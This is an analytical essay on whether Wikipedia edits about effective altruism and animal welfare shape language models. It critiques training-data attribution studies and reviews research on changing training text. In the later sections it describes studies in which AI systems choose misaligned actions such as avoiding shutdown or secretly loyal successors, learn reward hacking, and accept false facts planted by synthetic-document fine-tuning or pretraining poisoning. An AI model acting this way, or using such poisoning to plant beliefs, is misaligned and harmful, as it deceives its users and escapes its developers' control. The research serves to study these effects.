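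In a later LessWrong post, another writer announced a new Wikipedia article on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, and urged readers to fill similar gaps because journalists and policy staff often start with Wikipedia. Volunteer editors also run WikiProject Effective Altruism, which ranks articles by page views to help its members decide what to improve. Although page views are a sensible measure of human readership, they are a poor guide to how much of a model's training text covers an article's topic.

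### The complaint about FTX

In the same LessWrong discussion, a commenter complained that someone had "vandalized" the effective altruism article to put newcomers off the movement. Another user thought the complaint was about the references to FTX and Bankman-Fried throughout the article.

The late-2026 text gives that complaint some support. Its main passage on FTX has about 280 words, more than twice as many as its main passage on global poverty, the cause that many of the movement's best-known organisations started with. The introduction names FTX and Bankman-Fried but no charities. Someone who read only the introduction would learn that the movement had directed billions of dollars, but not that some of the money went to preventing malaria.

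But 280 words is only about 6% of an article of nearly 5,000, and the movement had close ties to Bankman-Fried. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of its founders, had lunch with Bankman-Fried, then a student, in 2012 and encouraged him to earn money and donate it instead of volunteering. Bankman-Fried later set up the FTX Future Fund, which took on MacAskill as an adviser and gave $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, where MacAskill had a board role. FTX's collapse also brought the movement much of its mainstream attention, so an encyclopedia that follows published coverage could hardly leave it out of the introduction.

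The philosopher Leif Wenar goes further, arguing that the FTX scandal grew out of the movement's way of reasoning, which he says counts expected benefits and neglects the harm philanthropy can do. If Wenar is right, FTX belongs near the centre of any account of effective altruism. If the fraud was one donor's crime, as MacAskill's condemnation of it implies, one sentence in the introduction and a passage in the body still seem fair. Either way, adding a sentence on what donors have paid for would do more to balance the introduction than cutting the sentence on FTX.

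Some recent edits to the introduction of Wikipedia's effective altruism article have made it more favourable to the movement. An earlier version appears to survive in the article on the rationalist community, which contains several phrases found in a 2025 copy of the introduction that editors have since changed. The earlier version called Bankman-Fried "a major funder of effective altruism", while the current one calls him "a major funder of some organisations in effective altruism". The earlier version said the movement's organisations had donated several hundred million dollars, and the current one says they have directed billions. Editors also removed a sentence about TESCREAL, a label that critics apply to a group of movements including effective altruism and rationalism, though the body of the article still covers the topic.

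### A new definition of effective altruism

The most important change to Wikipedia's *Effective altruism* was in the first sentence. In a February 2024 copy, the movement advocates "using evidence and reason to figure out how to benefit others". In a copy that a search service stored in July 2025, the movement advocates "impartially calculating benefits and prioritizing causes to provide the greatest good". The phrase about evidence and reason had moved to the second sentence, where it described the movement's motivation.

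Editors have since distanced Wikipedia further from that phrase. In April 2026 the second sentence still began "It is motivated by", according to a copy linked from *Effective Altruism* in Longterm Wiki, an encyclopedia from the AI safety community. By late 2026 that sentence began "Proponents describe the movement as". The quotation is the same in all these versions, but Wikipedia now attributes to supporters what it gave as its own definition in 2024.

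There are good reasons for the change. The old definition came from the movement itself, and it didn't distinguish effective altruism from much else, since nearly every charity likes to think it uses evidence and reason. Comparing causes without favouring any group of people is distinctive. But the new sentence has its own slant. "Calculating" sounds cold to many people, and "the greatest good" recalls utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being. MacAskill denies that effective altruism is a form of utilitarianism, while other philosophers argue that it keeps utilitarianism's core commitments. The article covers that dispute further down, but its first sentence already leans towards the critics.

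The definition in a model's training data depends on which copy of Wikipedia was used. The copies used to train Olmo 3 and the first Llama are both older than February 2024, so they probably had the old wording if they included the article. The March 2025 copy used to train the Comma models falls between the two dated versions and could have either wording.

The new wording is also much more useful for detecting Wikipedia's influence, because Wikipedia's editors seem to have coined "impartially calculating benefits". If a model with its search tool switched off defined effective altruism in those words, it would very likely have learned them from Wikipedia or from a page that copied it. MacAskill and the Centre for Effective Altruism have both used the phrase about evidence and reason, and it appears throughout the movement's writing, so a model that repeats it could have learned it almost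 anywhere.

A researcher could test this by giving several models the beginning of the sentence, "Effective altruism is a 21st-century philosophical and social movement that advocates", and comparing the probabilities they assign to the two endings. Every model should give the old ending a high probability because it is so common. If models trained after the edit give the new ending a much higher probability than models trained before it, that would suggest the edit had reached them. Even then, the new definition might rarely appear in ordinary answers, because paraphrase can undo an edit like this one. For example, Longterm Wiki's summary of the Wikipedia article describes effective altruism as a movement that "uses evidence and reasoning".

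## A test of whether editing Wikipedia changes a model

Comparing finished models can suggest that an edit reached them, but researchers can't control what else was in the training data. Brazilek and colleagues gained some control by training small models on text that volunteers had added to Wikipedia. The models became better at predicting text about animal welfare, but the experiments couldn't show whether they had also learned the volunteers' way of presenting the subject.

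The volunteers, a loose group called Pro-Animal Wikipedians (PAW), had made 125 edits to 115 articles about companies, politicians, public bodies and similar subjects. The authors' summary, *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, describes some of the edits. One covered a promise by the restaurant chain Olive Garden's parent company to phase out eggs from caged hens, and an advocacy group's complaint that progress was slow. Another covered activists' criticism of the African Development Bank for financing intensive animal farming. Gnauck belongs to PAW, and the authors disclose their ties to animal welfare organisations.

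The researchers wrote 80 queries about animal welfare, such as a question about a supermarket's welfare policy. They wrote another 90 about the same companies and people on other topics, such as how many stores the supermarket has. If the edits affected a model only on their own topic, they should matter for only the first set.

### Ranking passages with TrackStar

Training-data attribution means estimating which training documents most affected a given output. TrackStar, the first of the study's two attribution methods, compares gradients. When a model trains on a passage, the training program calculates how to adjust each weight so that the model would predict the passage slightly better. The gradient is the full list of these adjustments. If a document and a query have similar gradients, training on the document should also improve the model's predictions on the query.

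*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar to make this comparison practical for large models. TrackStar compresses each gradient, gives less weight to the parts that many queries share, and scales all gradients to the same size so that long documents don't score higher just because their gradients are large. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two resulting gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if their directions are unrelated.

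Brazilek and colleagues took 36 pairs of passages from 31 pages. Each pair had one passage about welfare and one about another subject, such as the company's history, both from the same page. For each query, they ranked all 72 passages using the gradients of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters. In a random ranking, welfare passages would fill half of the top places on average.

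Welfare passages made up 68% of the top five places and 64% of the top 15 on the welfare queries. On the general queries, they made up 52% and 48%, about what chance would produce. The researchers didn't train the model for this test, so the scores estimate what it would learn from the passages, whether or not Meta had already trained it on them.

A keyword search would probably have produced a similar or stronger result, since the welfare passages and the welfare queries share many words. Chang and colleagues found that an ordinary keyword-ranking method beat TrackStar at finding passages that state a given fact. TrackStar was better at finding passages that raised the model's probability of the right answer, but many of those didn't state the fact, and some only mentioned one of the names involved.

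TrackStar's scores also poorly predict how a model would change if a document were missing from its training data. The documentation for Bergson, the open-source software the researchers used, compares each method's scores with the results of retraining models without some of their data. The correlations are as low as about 0.1 for TrackStar and above 0.9 for MAGIC in favourable conditions.

### Removing documents with MAGIC

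MAGIC estimates how a model would have turned out if a document had been missing from its training data. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give every training document a weight, where 1 means that the document counts normally and 0 means that it is absent. They then work backwards through every step of training to calculate how a slight change in each weight would alter the model's loss on a query. (Loss is a measure of prediction error, and perplexity is calculated from it.) A straight-line estimate gives the effect of removing the document altogether:

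> predicted loss without the document = actual loss − slope

The slope is the rate at which the loss changes as the document's weight increases. A helpful document has a negative slope, so removing it raises the loss. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), one such calculation per query covers every subset of the training documents, without retraining the model for each one.

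Training on the same documents in a different order produces a slightly different model. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore fix the order in their method, MAGIC, which predicts how one particular model would have changed with different training data. They tested it by removing random 1% samples from the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a Google model, and retraining the model. MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses.

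For this test, Brazilek and colleagues took the welfare text from all 125 edits and removed entries with no text, leaving 118 passages. They mixed these with 118 random chunks of Wikipedia and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about one billion parameters, on the 236 documents in one pass. They repeated this with the documents in five different orders.

On the welfare queries, the ten most influential documents were all PAW edits in all five orders. On the general queries, four to six of the top ten were PAW edits, as chance would predict. The researchers also checked MAGIC's predictions for subsets of the documents. The predicted ranking matched the true one perfectly in all ten runs, so the scores are probably right for these small models.

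Even so, a single document had a modest effect. Removing an average PAW edit, which made up 1/236 of the fine-tuning set, would have raised the loss on welfare queries by 0.003 to 0.004 more than removing an average control would have. If the loss is measured in nats, as is usual, that is a 0.3% to 0.4% difference in perplexity.

The abstract of *Small edits, large models* describes results on the general queries as being at chance, which is true of the top ten. But the average PAW edit was slightly more influential than the average control on those queries, a statistically significant difference in four of the five orders. The difference was 6 to 30 times smaller than on the welfare queries. A little spillover isn't surprising, since the edits name the companies.

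### Training on one set or the other

In the third and simplest test, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the 118 PAW passages and another on the 118 random chunks, then measured each copy's perplexity on both sets (lower is better).

| Model | Perplexity on welfare text | Perplexity on random Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on PAW passages | 8.4 | 16.1 |
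| Trained on random chunks | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The headline improvement of 32% comes from comparing 8.4 with 12.4. The improvement over the original model was 29%. The abstract calls the welfare text "held-out", which would mean the model hadn't trained on it, but the methods section describes no such split. The researchers seem to have tested each model partly on the passages it had just been trained on.

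The random chunks have no subject in common, yet training on them improved prediction of them by 26%, nearly as much as the 29% gain on welfare text from training on the PAW passages. The 26% gain must have come mostly from something other than a shared topic. The model could have partly memorized the passages or learned the quirks of their formatting. (The controls came from WikiText-103, a dataset that puts a space before every comma and full stop.) The same causes could account for much of the gain on welfare text.

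### Topic and framing

None of the three tests compared two accounts of animal welfare. The first used passages about company histories and store locations as controls, and the other two used random Wikipedia text. A poultry trade association could have written a section that described the same egg policy, hens and cages but called the policy a costly mistake. Training on that section would probably also have improved the model's predictions of text about hens and cages, and the section might have ranked just as high.

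Brazilek and colleagues suggest that future studies use welfare text by other writers to separate PAW's framing from the topic. The results also don't directly show how a chatbot would answer, because the queries listed in the paper are questions and search phrases without answers. A model could get better at predicting the wording of a question about a supermarket's welfare policy without describing the policy any differently.

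Brazilek soon found that these methods worked badly for studying a writer's stance. For *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) wrote pairs of short passages about the same scene involving animals that differed in only one feature of style, such as moral vocabulary. They first tried MAGIC, but as they increased the number of pairs from 100 to 1,000, the measured effects shrank towards zero, and the largest ones changed direction between versions of the dataset.

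They then measured perplexity. Moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects, but these almost disappeared once both passages in each pair contained the same welfare words. They took this to mean that the model had been learning vocabulary rather than a stance. The PAW study's fine-tuning test has the same weakness to a greater degree, because its welfare passages and controls shared hardly any subject matter.

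Brazilek and Dunn replaced both methods with a test of 50 questions, each with two prepared answers that share nearly all their welfare vocabulary but reach different conclusions. One example, given in the summary of *Assert, don't describe*, is whether shoppers should switch to cage-free eggs. Both answers accept that caged hens suffer harm, but one concludes that cage-free eggs are the right choice and the other that they cost too much. The researchers measured how much more probability the model assigned to the pro-animal answer than to the other.

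The original Llama 3.2 1B already preferred the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions, with an average score of 0.77. Training on 100 passages that called animals "trembling" or "frightened" lowered the score to 0.66. Training on unemotional versions of the same passages lowered it further, to 0.49. So training on sympathetic text about animals can weaken a model's preference for pro-animal answers, perhaps because a small, narrow set of passages disrupts what the model learned from a much larger and more varied one.

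Assertive passages left the model more favourable to animals than tentative ones did, and moral vocabulary left it more favourable than procedural language. Nine of the ten stylistic features had a statistically significant effect on Llama 3.2 1B, and six did on Mistral 7B, a model about seven times larger. But the pro-animal answers in the test also tended to be plain assertions, while the others more often conceded a point first, so assertive training text may only have taught the models to prefer assertive sentences. The authors acknowledge this mismatch but consider the effects robust enough to reflect stance.

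If the finding holds up, encyclopedia articles are a poor way to change a model's opinions, because Wikipedia's rules encourage attributed, measured statements. The PAW edits that ranked highest under MAGIC contained specific commitments, organisations and years. Those details would help a model predict later text about the same commitments, which is useful to campaigners even if the model's opinion of factory farming doesn't change.

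### The estimate for leading models

Brazilek and colleagues go much further than their small experiments in one respect. They argue that PAW's edits have already shaped how leading models handle animal welfare. This depends on their estimate that dilution weakens an edit only two to five times in a leading model. They assume that a leading model trains on 15 trillion tokens, that its developers give Wikipedia three times its natural weight, and that they run through the data three times. They compare this with about 1 trillion tokens for their own small model:

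> dilution = 15 trillion ÷ (3 × 3 × 1 trillion) ≈ 1.7

They don't explain how they get from this figure to the range of two to five.

The formula's result depends heavily on the assumed amount of repetition. Extra weight often just means extra passes, so multiplying a weight of three by three passes may count the same repetition twice. The formula gives a dilution of 5 with three passes in total, and 22 with the 0.68 passes in Olmo 3's pretraining.

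The figure for the small model is also wrong. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.2 1B*, a catalogue page for the model, gives its pretraining data as up to 9 trillion tokens. Entering 9 trillion would make the effect of an edit about five times stronger in the larger model. This odd result arises because the formula allows for repeated Wikipedia text only in the larger model. If both models repeat Wikipedia equally, repetition cancels out and the dilution is 15 ÷ 9, which is coincidentally also about 1.7.

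The estimate would still be unreliable if these inputs were corrected, because it compares the pretraining of two models. The researchers measured the effects of fine-tuning under MAGIC and in the third test. PAW passages made up half of the fine-tuning documents but would be a far smaller share of a pretraining corpus. If each of the 118 passages had 500 tokens, nine passes over them would total 531,000 tokens, or about one part in 28 million of a 15-trillion-token corpus.

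The effect on welfare queries would shrink far less, since most of the other text has nothing to do with hens or supermarkets. How much it would shrink is unknown. Brazilek and Dunn say that influence at the scale of trillions of tokens is an open question, and that no attribution method within an academic budget currently addresses it directly.

Brazilek and colleagues name GPT-4 among the models already trained on PAW's edits. But the training data for the original GPT-4 mostly ended in September 2021. One of the most influential edits concerned Senator Dianne Feinstein's record on the 2023 farm bill, so only newer models could have learned from it.

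The paper's conclusion is more plausible for a regional supermarket's egg policy, which few people write about, than a similar claim would be for effective altruism or AI safety.

### A version for effective altruism or AI safety

A study of framing would need at least two accounts of the same subject. Wikipedia's old revisions could supply them. One set of training passages could use the 2024 definition of effective altruism, based on evidence and reason, and another the later definition about "impartially calculating benefits". A third set would cover something unrelated. The researcher would train copies of one model on each set, keeping everything else the same, and compare their scores on a measure such as how favourably they describe the movement:

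> topic effect = average score of the two effective altruism models − score of the unrelated model
>
> framing effect = score of one effective altruism model − score of the other

The fine-tuning test in the PAW study compared a welfare model with an unrelated one, so its result combines the two effects. Separating them requires only one more set of passages. Training the models directly would also be more reliable than using MAGIC, because MAGIC's scores became unstable when the paired passages were very similar.

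The choice of score matters as much as the choice of passages. A pair of test answers about FTX could share both vocabulary and sentence structure:

> The FTX fraud was one donor's crime, and it reveals little about the movement's reasoning.

> The FTX fraud was more than one donor's crime, and it reveals a flaw in the movement's reasoning.

The researcher would also need to collect answers to ordinary questions, because few people ask a chatbot to choose between two sentences. After giving each model the usual chatbot training, the researcher could ask it what effective altruism is and record whether the answer mentioned malaria nets or Bankman-Fried first. Whoever scored the answers shouldn't know which model each one came from.

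The test would be more realistic if the training set also included competing text about the movement. The researcher could keep one version of the encyclopedia article, add 10, 100 or 1,000 forum posts and newspaper articles, and see when the framing effect disappeared. Repeating the article once, three times or ten times would show how much extra weight it needs for the effect to persist. For AI safety, the two versions of the article could mention the same researchers and papers but present alignment either as a branch of engineering or as the theory of a small group.

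Readers of *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia* suggested cheaper tests that use existing models. One proposed comparing claims that are on Wikipedia with claims that aren't, matched by how likely they are to be true and how often they appear elsewhere. Another proposed finding a model whose training data included only about half of PAW's edits and testing it on all of them. Either test could show whether a model had learned a fact because it was on Wikipedia. Studying framing would require edits that changed how an article presented facts the model had already learned, such as moving FTX from the body of an article to its introduction.

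## Experiments that change what training text says about AI

Researchers have rewritten, removed or invented training text about AI systems and about single facts, then measured the effect on the resulting models' choices and claims. Most of the models' responses became more consistent with the new text, at least on questions close to it. But the researchers changed between about a million and several billion tokens, while a long encyclopedia article has about 6,000. Later training also sometimes erased the effect.

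### AI systems in the pretraining corpus

Much of what people write about AI describes machines that deceive or overpower them. Some safety researchers worry that a model trained on this writing will learn to behave the same way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by comparing 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training text differed mainly in how it portrayed AI. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text, and midtraining used another 50 billion.

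One model was trained on ordinary web text. For a second, filtered model, the researchers removed documents that discussed AI or described hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which cut 9.3% of the pretraining text. They trained two more models on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents (5.5 billion tokens per model), which other language models had written as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and stories. One of these models got negative documents, in which an AI that could do something like avoid being shut down did so. The other got positive documents, in which the AI behaved well, often after considering the alternative.

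The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers intend. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action when the researchers told it in the prompt that it was an AI. Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, used 2.15 million sample conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

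| Training text about AI | Misaligned choices before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 41% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 31% |
| Negative documents throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Negative documents at the end | 74% | 48% |
| Positive documents throughout | 9% | 12% |
| Positive documents at the end | 1% | 14% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% may only mean that the model's preference became weaker. The 74% is clearer evidence that negative portrayals can change a model's choices. The researchers got that result by training the finished ordinary model on another billion tokens, half of them from negative documents. Those 500 million tokens had a much larger effect than 5.5 billion spread throughout training.

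If this holds for other subjects, the training stage at which an encyclopedia's text is used could matter as much as the amount of text. Olmo 3's developers used their Wikipedia-based questions in midtraining, where a small source may have more effect.

The invented documents closely matched the test, because the researchers had generated thousands of them for each of the 2,671 scenarios behind the table's figures. On another 1,503 scenarios that the researchers held back, the positive documents still cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6%. Negative documents had no effect on the held-back scenarios when they were spread throughout training, but raised the rate to 68% when they came at the end of training.

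Tice and colleagues also tried adding classic novels rewritten to include kindly AI companions. These worked much less well than the invented articles, perhaps because novels are mostly plot and scenery. If so, encyclopedia articles, which are dense with description, should teach a model more per word than novels do. But the novels were also much less like the test questions than the invented articles were, which could explain the difference.

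Training a model on descriptions of an AI's behaviour can change how the model behaves, even without examples of that behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary report from the AI company Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Anthropic's Claude models tend to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how a task is scored. The documents didn't demonstrate reward hacking, but training on them could make it more or less common.

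### How much survives later training

The effects of positive portrayals lasted through post-training better than those of negative ones. Before post-training, the model given positive documents throughout training chose misaligned actions 36 percentage points less often than the ordinary model, and afterwards it still chose them 29 points less often. The model given negative documents late in training chose them 29 points more often than the ordinary model before post-training, but only about 7 points more often afterwards. This may be because post-training pushes models towards good behaviour anyway, which would reinforce the effect of the positive documents and counteract that of the negative ones.

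It doesn't explain why the model trained on negative documents throughout behaved better than the ordinary model, at 27% against 41%. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen more of it. If so, critical text about a subject could make it easier for developers to train a chatbot to speak well of that subject. This is speculative, but it is a reason not to infer a chatbot's tone from that of its pretraining text.

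Effects that post-training hides may also come back. In a LessWrong summary of the same title, *Alignment Pretraining*, the researchers report that further fine-tuning on harmless material partly undid post-training, moving the models back towards the rates they had shown before it. A company that fine-tunes an open model for its customers could therefore bring back a bias that the original developer had suppressed.

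OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a larger test that found a much smaller effect. Researchers trained copies of a model about the size of the company's o4-mini on 340 million tokens of either the positive or the negative documents. They then trained both copies, and a third that had been given neither set, in mathematics, coding and reasoning. They left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the result.

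On the original multiple-choice questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On more realistic chat tests, the positive and negative copies mostly scored about the same, and both did as well as the third copy or better. On tests where the model worked as an agent, the three did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent topic, regardless of how the AI in them behaved.

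The two studies differed in their models, later training and amount of text, so the second doesn't refute the first. But it suggests that a portrayal's effect is easiest to find with questions that resemble the training text. For example, a researcher who asked a model only to define effective altruism might find an encyclopedia's influence and wrongly assume that it extended to the model's advice about donations.

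### Implanting a false fact

Researchers can also try to make a model accept a chosen false claim. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method published by Anthropic, called synthetic document fine-tuning, in four main steps.

1. The researchers write a detailed account of a world where the claim is true. In one such world, bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.
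2. A language model picks out the key facts, lists types of document that might mention them, such as news articles and textbooks, and suggests several specific documents of each type.
3. The model writes the documents, then revises them to make them more realistic and consistent.
4. The researchers fine-tune another model on the results, usually 40,000 documents, as though they were ordinary pretraining text.

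The researchers count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in many situations. They asked multiple-choice and open questions, and also showed the model a true and a false account side by side and asked which was more likely. Fine-tuned models accepted most of the false claims, which included a plausible one about twelve countries bidding for the 2034 football World Cup. (Saudi Arabia was the only bidder.)

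The method partly failed on the most absurd claims. A model trained on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity used that law to solve a physics problem, but identified the inverse square law as correct when given descriptions of both.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a model holds such beliefs. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some of their questions never mentioned the fact. For a false claim about cake, they asked about safety rules in commercial kitchens and had the model estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. They also warned the model that its recent training had included something false, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

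The models retained most plausible claims, used them in indirect reasoning and defended them in debate, sometimes with supporting details from the invented documents. A false claim given only in the prompt also affected a model's answers, but the model often abandoned it when challenged.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) similarly found that even a model specially trained to accept facts listed in its prompt gave way more easily when challenged than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. A chatbot that fetches a Wikipedia article might repeat the article's framing at first, then drop it when the user objects.

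Slocum and colleagues also tested the models with linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate whether it treats a statement as true. Standard probes classed most of the implanted claims as true. Probes trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from real knowledge identified most of the falsehoods, but they missed all of the claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

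### What makes a claim take hold

The best predictor Slocum and colleagues found was the probability the original model assigned to the claim, which alone accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most of their tests. Competing accounts of effective altruism would pass easily, because neither "the FTX fraud reveals a flaw in the movement's reasoning" nor its opposite contradicts basic knowledge of the world.

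The researchers varied the sources' apparent authority by rewriting the documents to credit the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody, and the models learned the claims equally well in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened some results, but it changed more than how authoritative the documents seemed. Wikipedia's reputation may therefore give its text little extra weight in training, unless developers choose to repeat that text.

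The variety of the documents mattered more. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, paraphrases of a single account worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked directly about the claim, but much less well on indirect questions. Plain explanatory passages also did worse than invented news stories, papers and other documents of the same total length.

A Wikipedia article and the sites that copy it are more like the paraphrases. If journalists and bloggers repeated an edit in their own words, it could affect a model more deeply, but by then most of the influential text would no longer be Wikipedia's.

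Fine-tuning also made models bring up the implanted subject when it was only distantly relevant. The researchers reduced this by mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text and putting a special tag before each invented document. This side effect is relevant to framing because a model could learn to bring up FTX whenever someone asks about charity, even if its beliefs about the fraud didn't change.

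Smaller models gave more mixed results. *What happens when you train models on false facts* tested how far implanted beliefs spread. A three-billion-parameter model extended the new claim to related beliefs but also changed unrelated ones. An eight-billion-parameter model mostly preserved unrelated beliefs but didn't always update related ones. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued a model's pretraining on false text and found that the changes persisted when the researchers reworded their questions but weakened when they asked in another language.

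### Beliefs that models state but don't apply

A model can defend a claim in conversation without applying it in later training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to expose flaws in tests. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. Next, they trained it on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. Models that learn to cheat this way often start misbehaving in other situations, such as by framing a colleague. The researchers hoped that seeing cheating as acceptable would prevent the model from doing so.

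The model trained on the documents misbehaved more than one that had never seen them. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. Telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable did prevent the wider misbehaviour, so the idea itself was sound.

In a separate test, Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with particular, unrelated ethical views. After the model learned to cheat, it expressed those views. They conclude that using documents to add a new association works fairly predictably, but replacing an old one is difficult.

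Web text already links effective altruism with both malaria nets and Bankman-Fried. If the same pattern holds, an encyclopedia article on effective altruism that left out FTX would do little to weaken the movement's link with Bankman-Fried.

Fine-tuning a finished chatbot also has side effects that pretraining might not have. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that training on invented documents made chatbots more credulous about unrelated things. After this training, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. The tag that Slocum and colleagues used reduced this problem, so it's less of a worry for their results.

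Nutter and colleagues then trained the base model, the version before post-training, on the documents and added the resulting weight changes to the finished chatbot. This avoided much of the damage but, in a test with five false claims, implanted them slightly less strongly, scoring 82 out of 100 instead of 93. Since an encyclopedia's text normally enters a model's training before post-training, experiments on finished chatbots may somewhat overstate its effect.

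### Reputations, and the amount of text

Few of these experiments concern anything like a movement's reputation. The closest is *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), in which researchers added text favouring one side of a comparison, such as one product over a rival, to a pretraining corpus. After the usual chatbot training, the models still leaned towards the promoted side, even on questions that weren't in the added text. Like a view of effective altruism, a preference between products is a matter of judgement, though a much simpler one.

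*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their political views shifted most on questions close to the training topics and less on more distant ones, though the training still affected their results on a test of gender bias. However, training on conversations shapes a chatbot's opinions more directly than training on encyclopedia articles.

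All of these effects required a lot of text. The table converts the amounts into copies of the 5,000-word (6,150-token) article used earlier to estimate Wikipedia's weight in GPT-3.

| Experiment | New text, in tokens | Equivalent number of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, documents throughout training | 5.5 billion | 890,000 |
| Tice and colleagues, documents at the end | 500 million | 81,000 |
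| OpenAI | 340 million | 55,000 |
| Jose and Stastny | 200 million | 33,000 |
| Slocum and colleagues, main experiments | 20 million | 3,300 |
| Slocum and colleagues, where false beliefs began to appear | 1 to 5 million | 160 to 810 |

The last row is the most favourable to an encyclopedia. Slocum and colleagues also found that repeating a smaller set of documents worked nearly as well for plausible claims, so repeated passes should count towards the total. A hundred Wikipedia articles about these movements, repeated as often as GPT-3's developers repeated Wikipedia, would come to about 2.1 million tokens, which is within the range. A single article would come to about 21,000.

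The forums reach these amounts much more easily. The roughly 30 million words of posts estimated earlier come to about 37 million tokens, nearly twice as many as Slocum and colleagues used in their main experiments. But their invented documents had an advantage over Wikipedia and the forums, because they made up half of the fine-tuning text and all supported the same claim.

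## What models write about these movements from memory

Language models writing from memory about effective altruism and the rationalists tend to open much as Wikipedia does, but they often leave out controversies that Wikipedia puts in its introductions. The evidence comes from LLMpedia, a collection of about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles that three models wrote without looking anything up, so any trace of Wikipedia in them must come from the models' training or their instructions.

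In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote about a million of the articles in their collection. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote about 120,000 each, and the rest come from smaller experiments.

The sources disagree about which DeepSeek model it was. The paper names V3-0324, but the LLMpedia website names the newer V3.2, as do the project's page at the research centre ScaDS.AI, *LLMpedia*, and a later paper about the website, Saeed and Razniewski's *LLMPEDIA* (2026). V3.2 more likely wrote the published articles, because DeepSeek's articles about LessWrong and Yudkowsky also carry that label.

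### How the models built an encyclopedia

Each model started with Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American military research during the Second World War, and then followed its own links to other subjects.

1. The model proposes section headings suited to the subject, usually six or seven.
2. It writes an article under those headings and marks links to other subjects.
3. The software merges different spellings of a name, and the model rejects links that are too general for an article of their own, such as "engineer". A further check merges duplicates such as Germany and Deutschland.
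4. The remaining links become the subjects of new articles.

The researchers asked for a neutral, evidence-based tone and about 716 words, the average length of a Wikipedia article. They also asked for at least three to five links in every sentence, all to proper nouns such as people, institutions and events.

The three models soon went in different directions. Among the first 120,000 subjects from each, only 7.3% appeared in all three sets.

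LLMpedia's article *EA* was created from a link in its article on the video game company Vivendi Universal Games. There, "EA" almost certainly stood for Electronic Arts, another games company, but the model wrote about effective altruism. This probably happened because the writing prompt gave the subject's name and the headings, but not the article that had linked to it.

### How well the claims held up

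Saeed and Razniewski checked each article by having GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, pick out up to ten factual claims. The model compared each claim with the subject's Wikipedia article and labelled it supported, refuted or unverifiable. A second round of checks used evidence from other sites, mainly from a list of 133 that included Britannica and Reuters. A human annotator agreed with 88% of 99 sampled verdicts based on Wikipedia.

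In a random sample of 1,000 articles written by GPT-5-mini, 567 were on subjects that Wikipedia covers. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims in those articles and refuted 1.2%, while 30.5% were unverifiable. For subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover, the other sites supported 57.6% of the claims on which they had usable evidence.

The share of claims that Wikipedia supported fell with distance from the model's starting point, from 94.0% one link from Bush to 56.0% six links away. GPT-5-mini's articles on effective altruism, Yudkowsky and his research institute are all four links away, where Wikipedia supported 72.6% of sampled claims and refuted 1.4%.

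Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model doesn't produce more false claims as its subjects become more obscure. Their method can't establish this, because it counts a claim as refuted only if the evidence explicitly contradicts it. For example, LLMpedia's article on the philosopher William MacAskill lists the University of Gothenburg among his universities, alongside Oxford and Cambridge. Wikipedia doesn't mention Gothenburg or rule it out, so the method would probably class this error as unverifiable. The later paper more carefully states that unverifiable claims may be either obscure knowledge or plausible inventions.

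The method also reveals little about framing. The researchers told the checking model to skip opinions and vague statements, so much of these articles' coverage of criticism goes unchecked. They acknowledge that an article could score well and still be unbalanced or leave out something important.

### The comparison with Grokipedia

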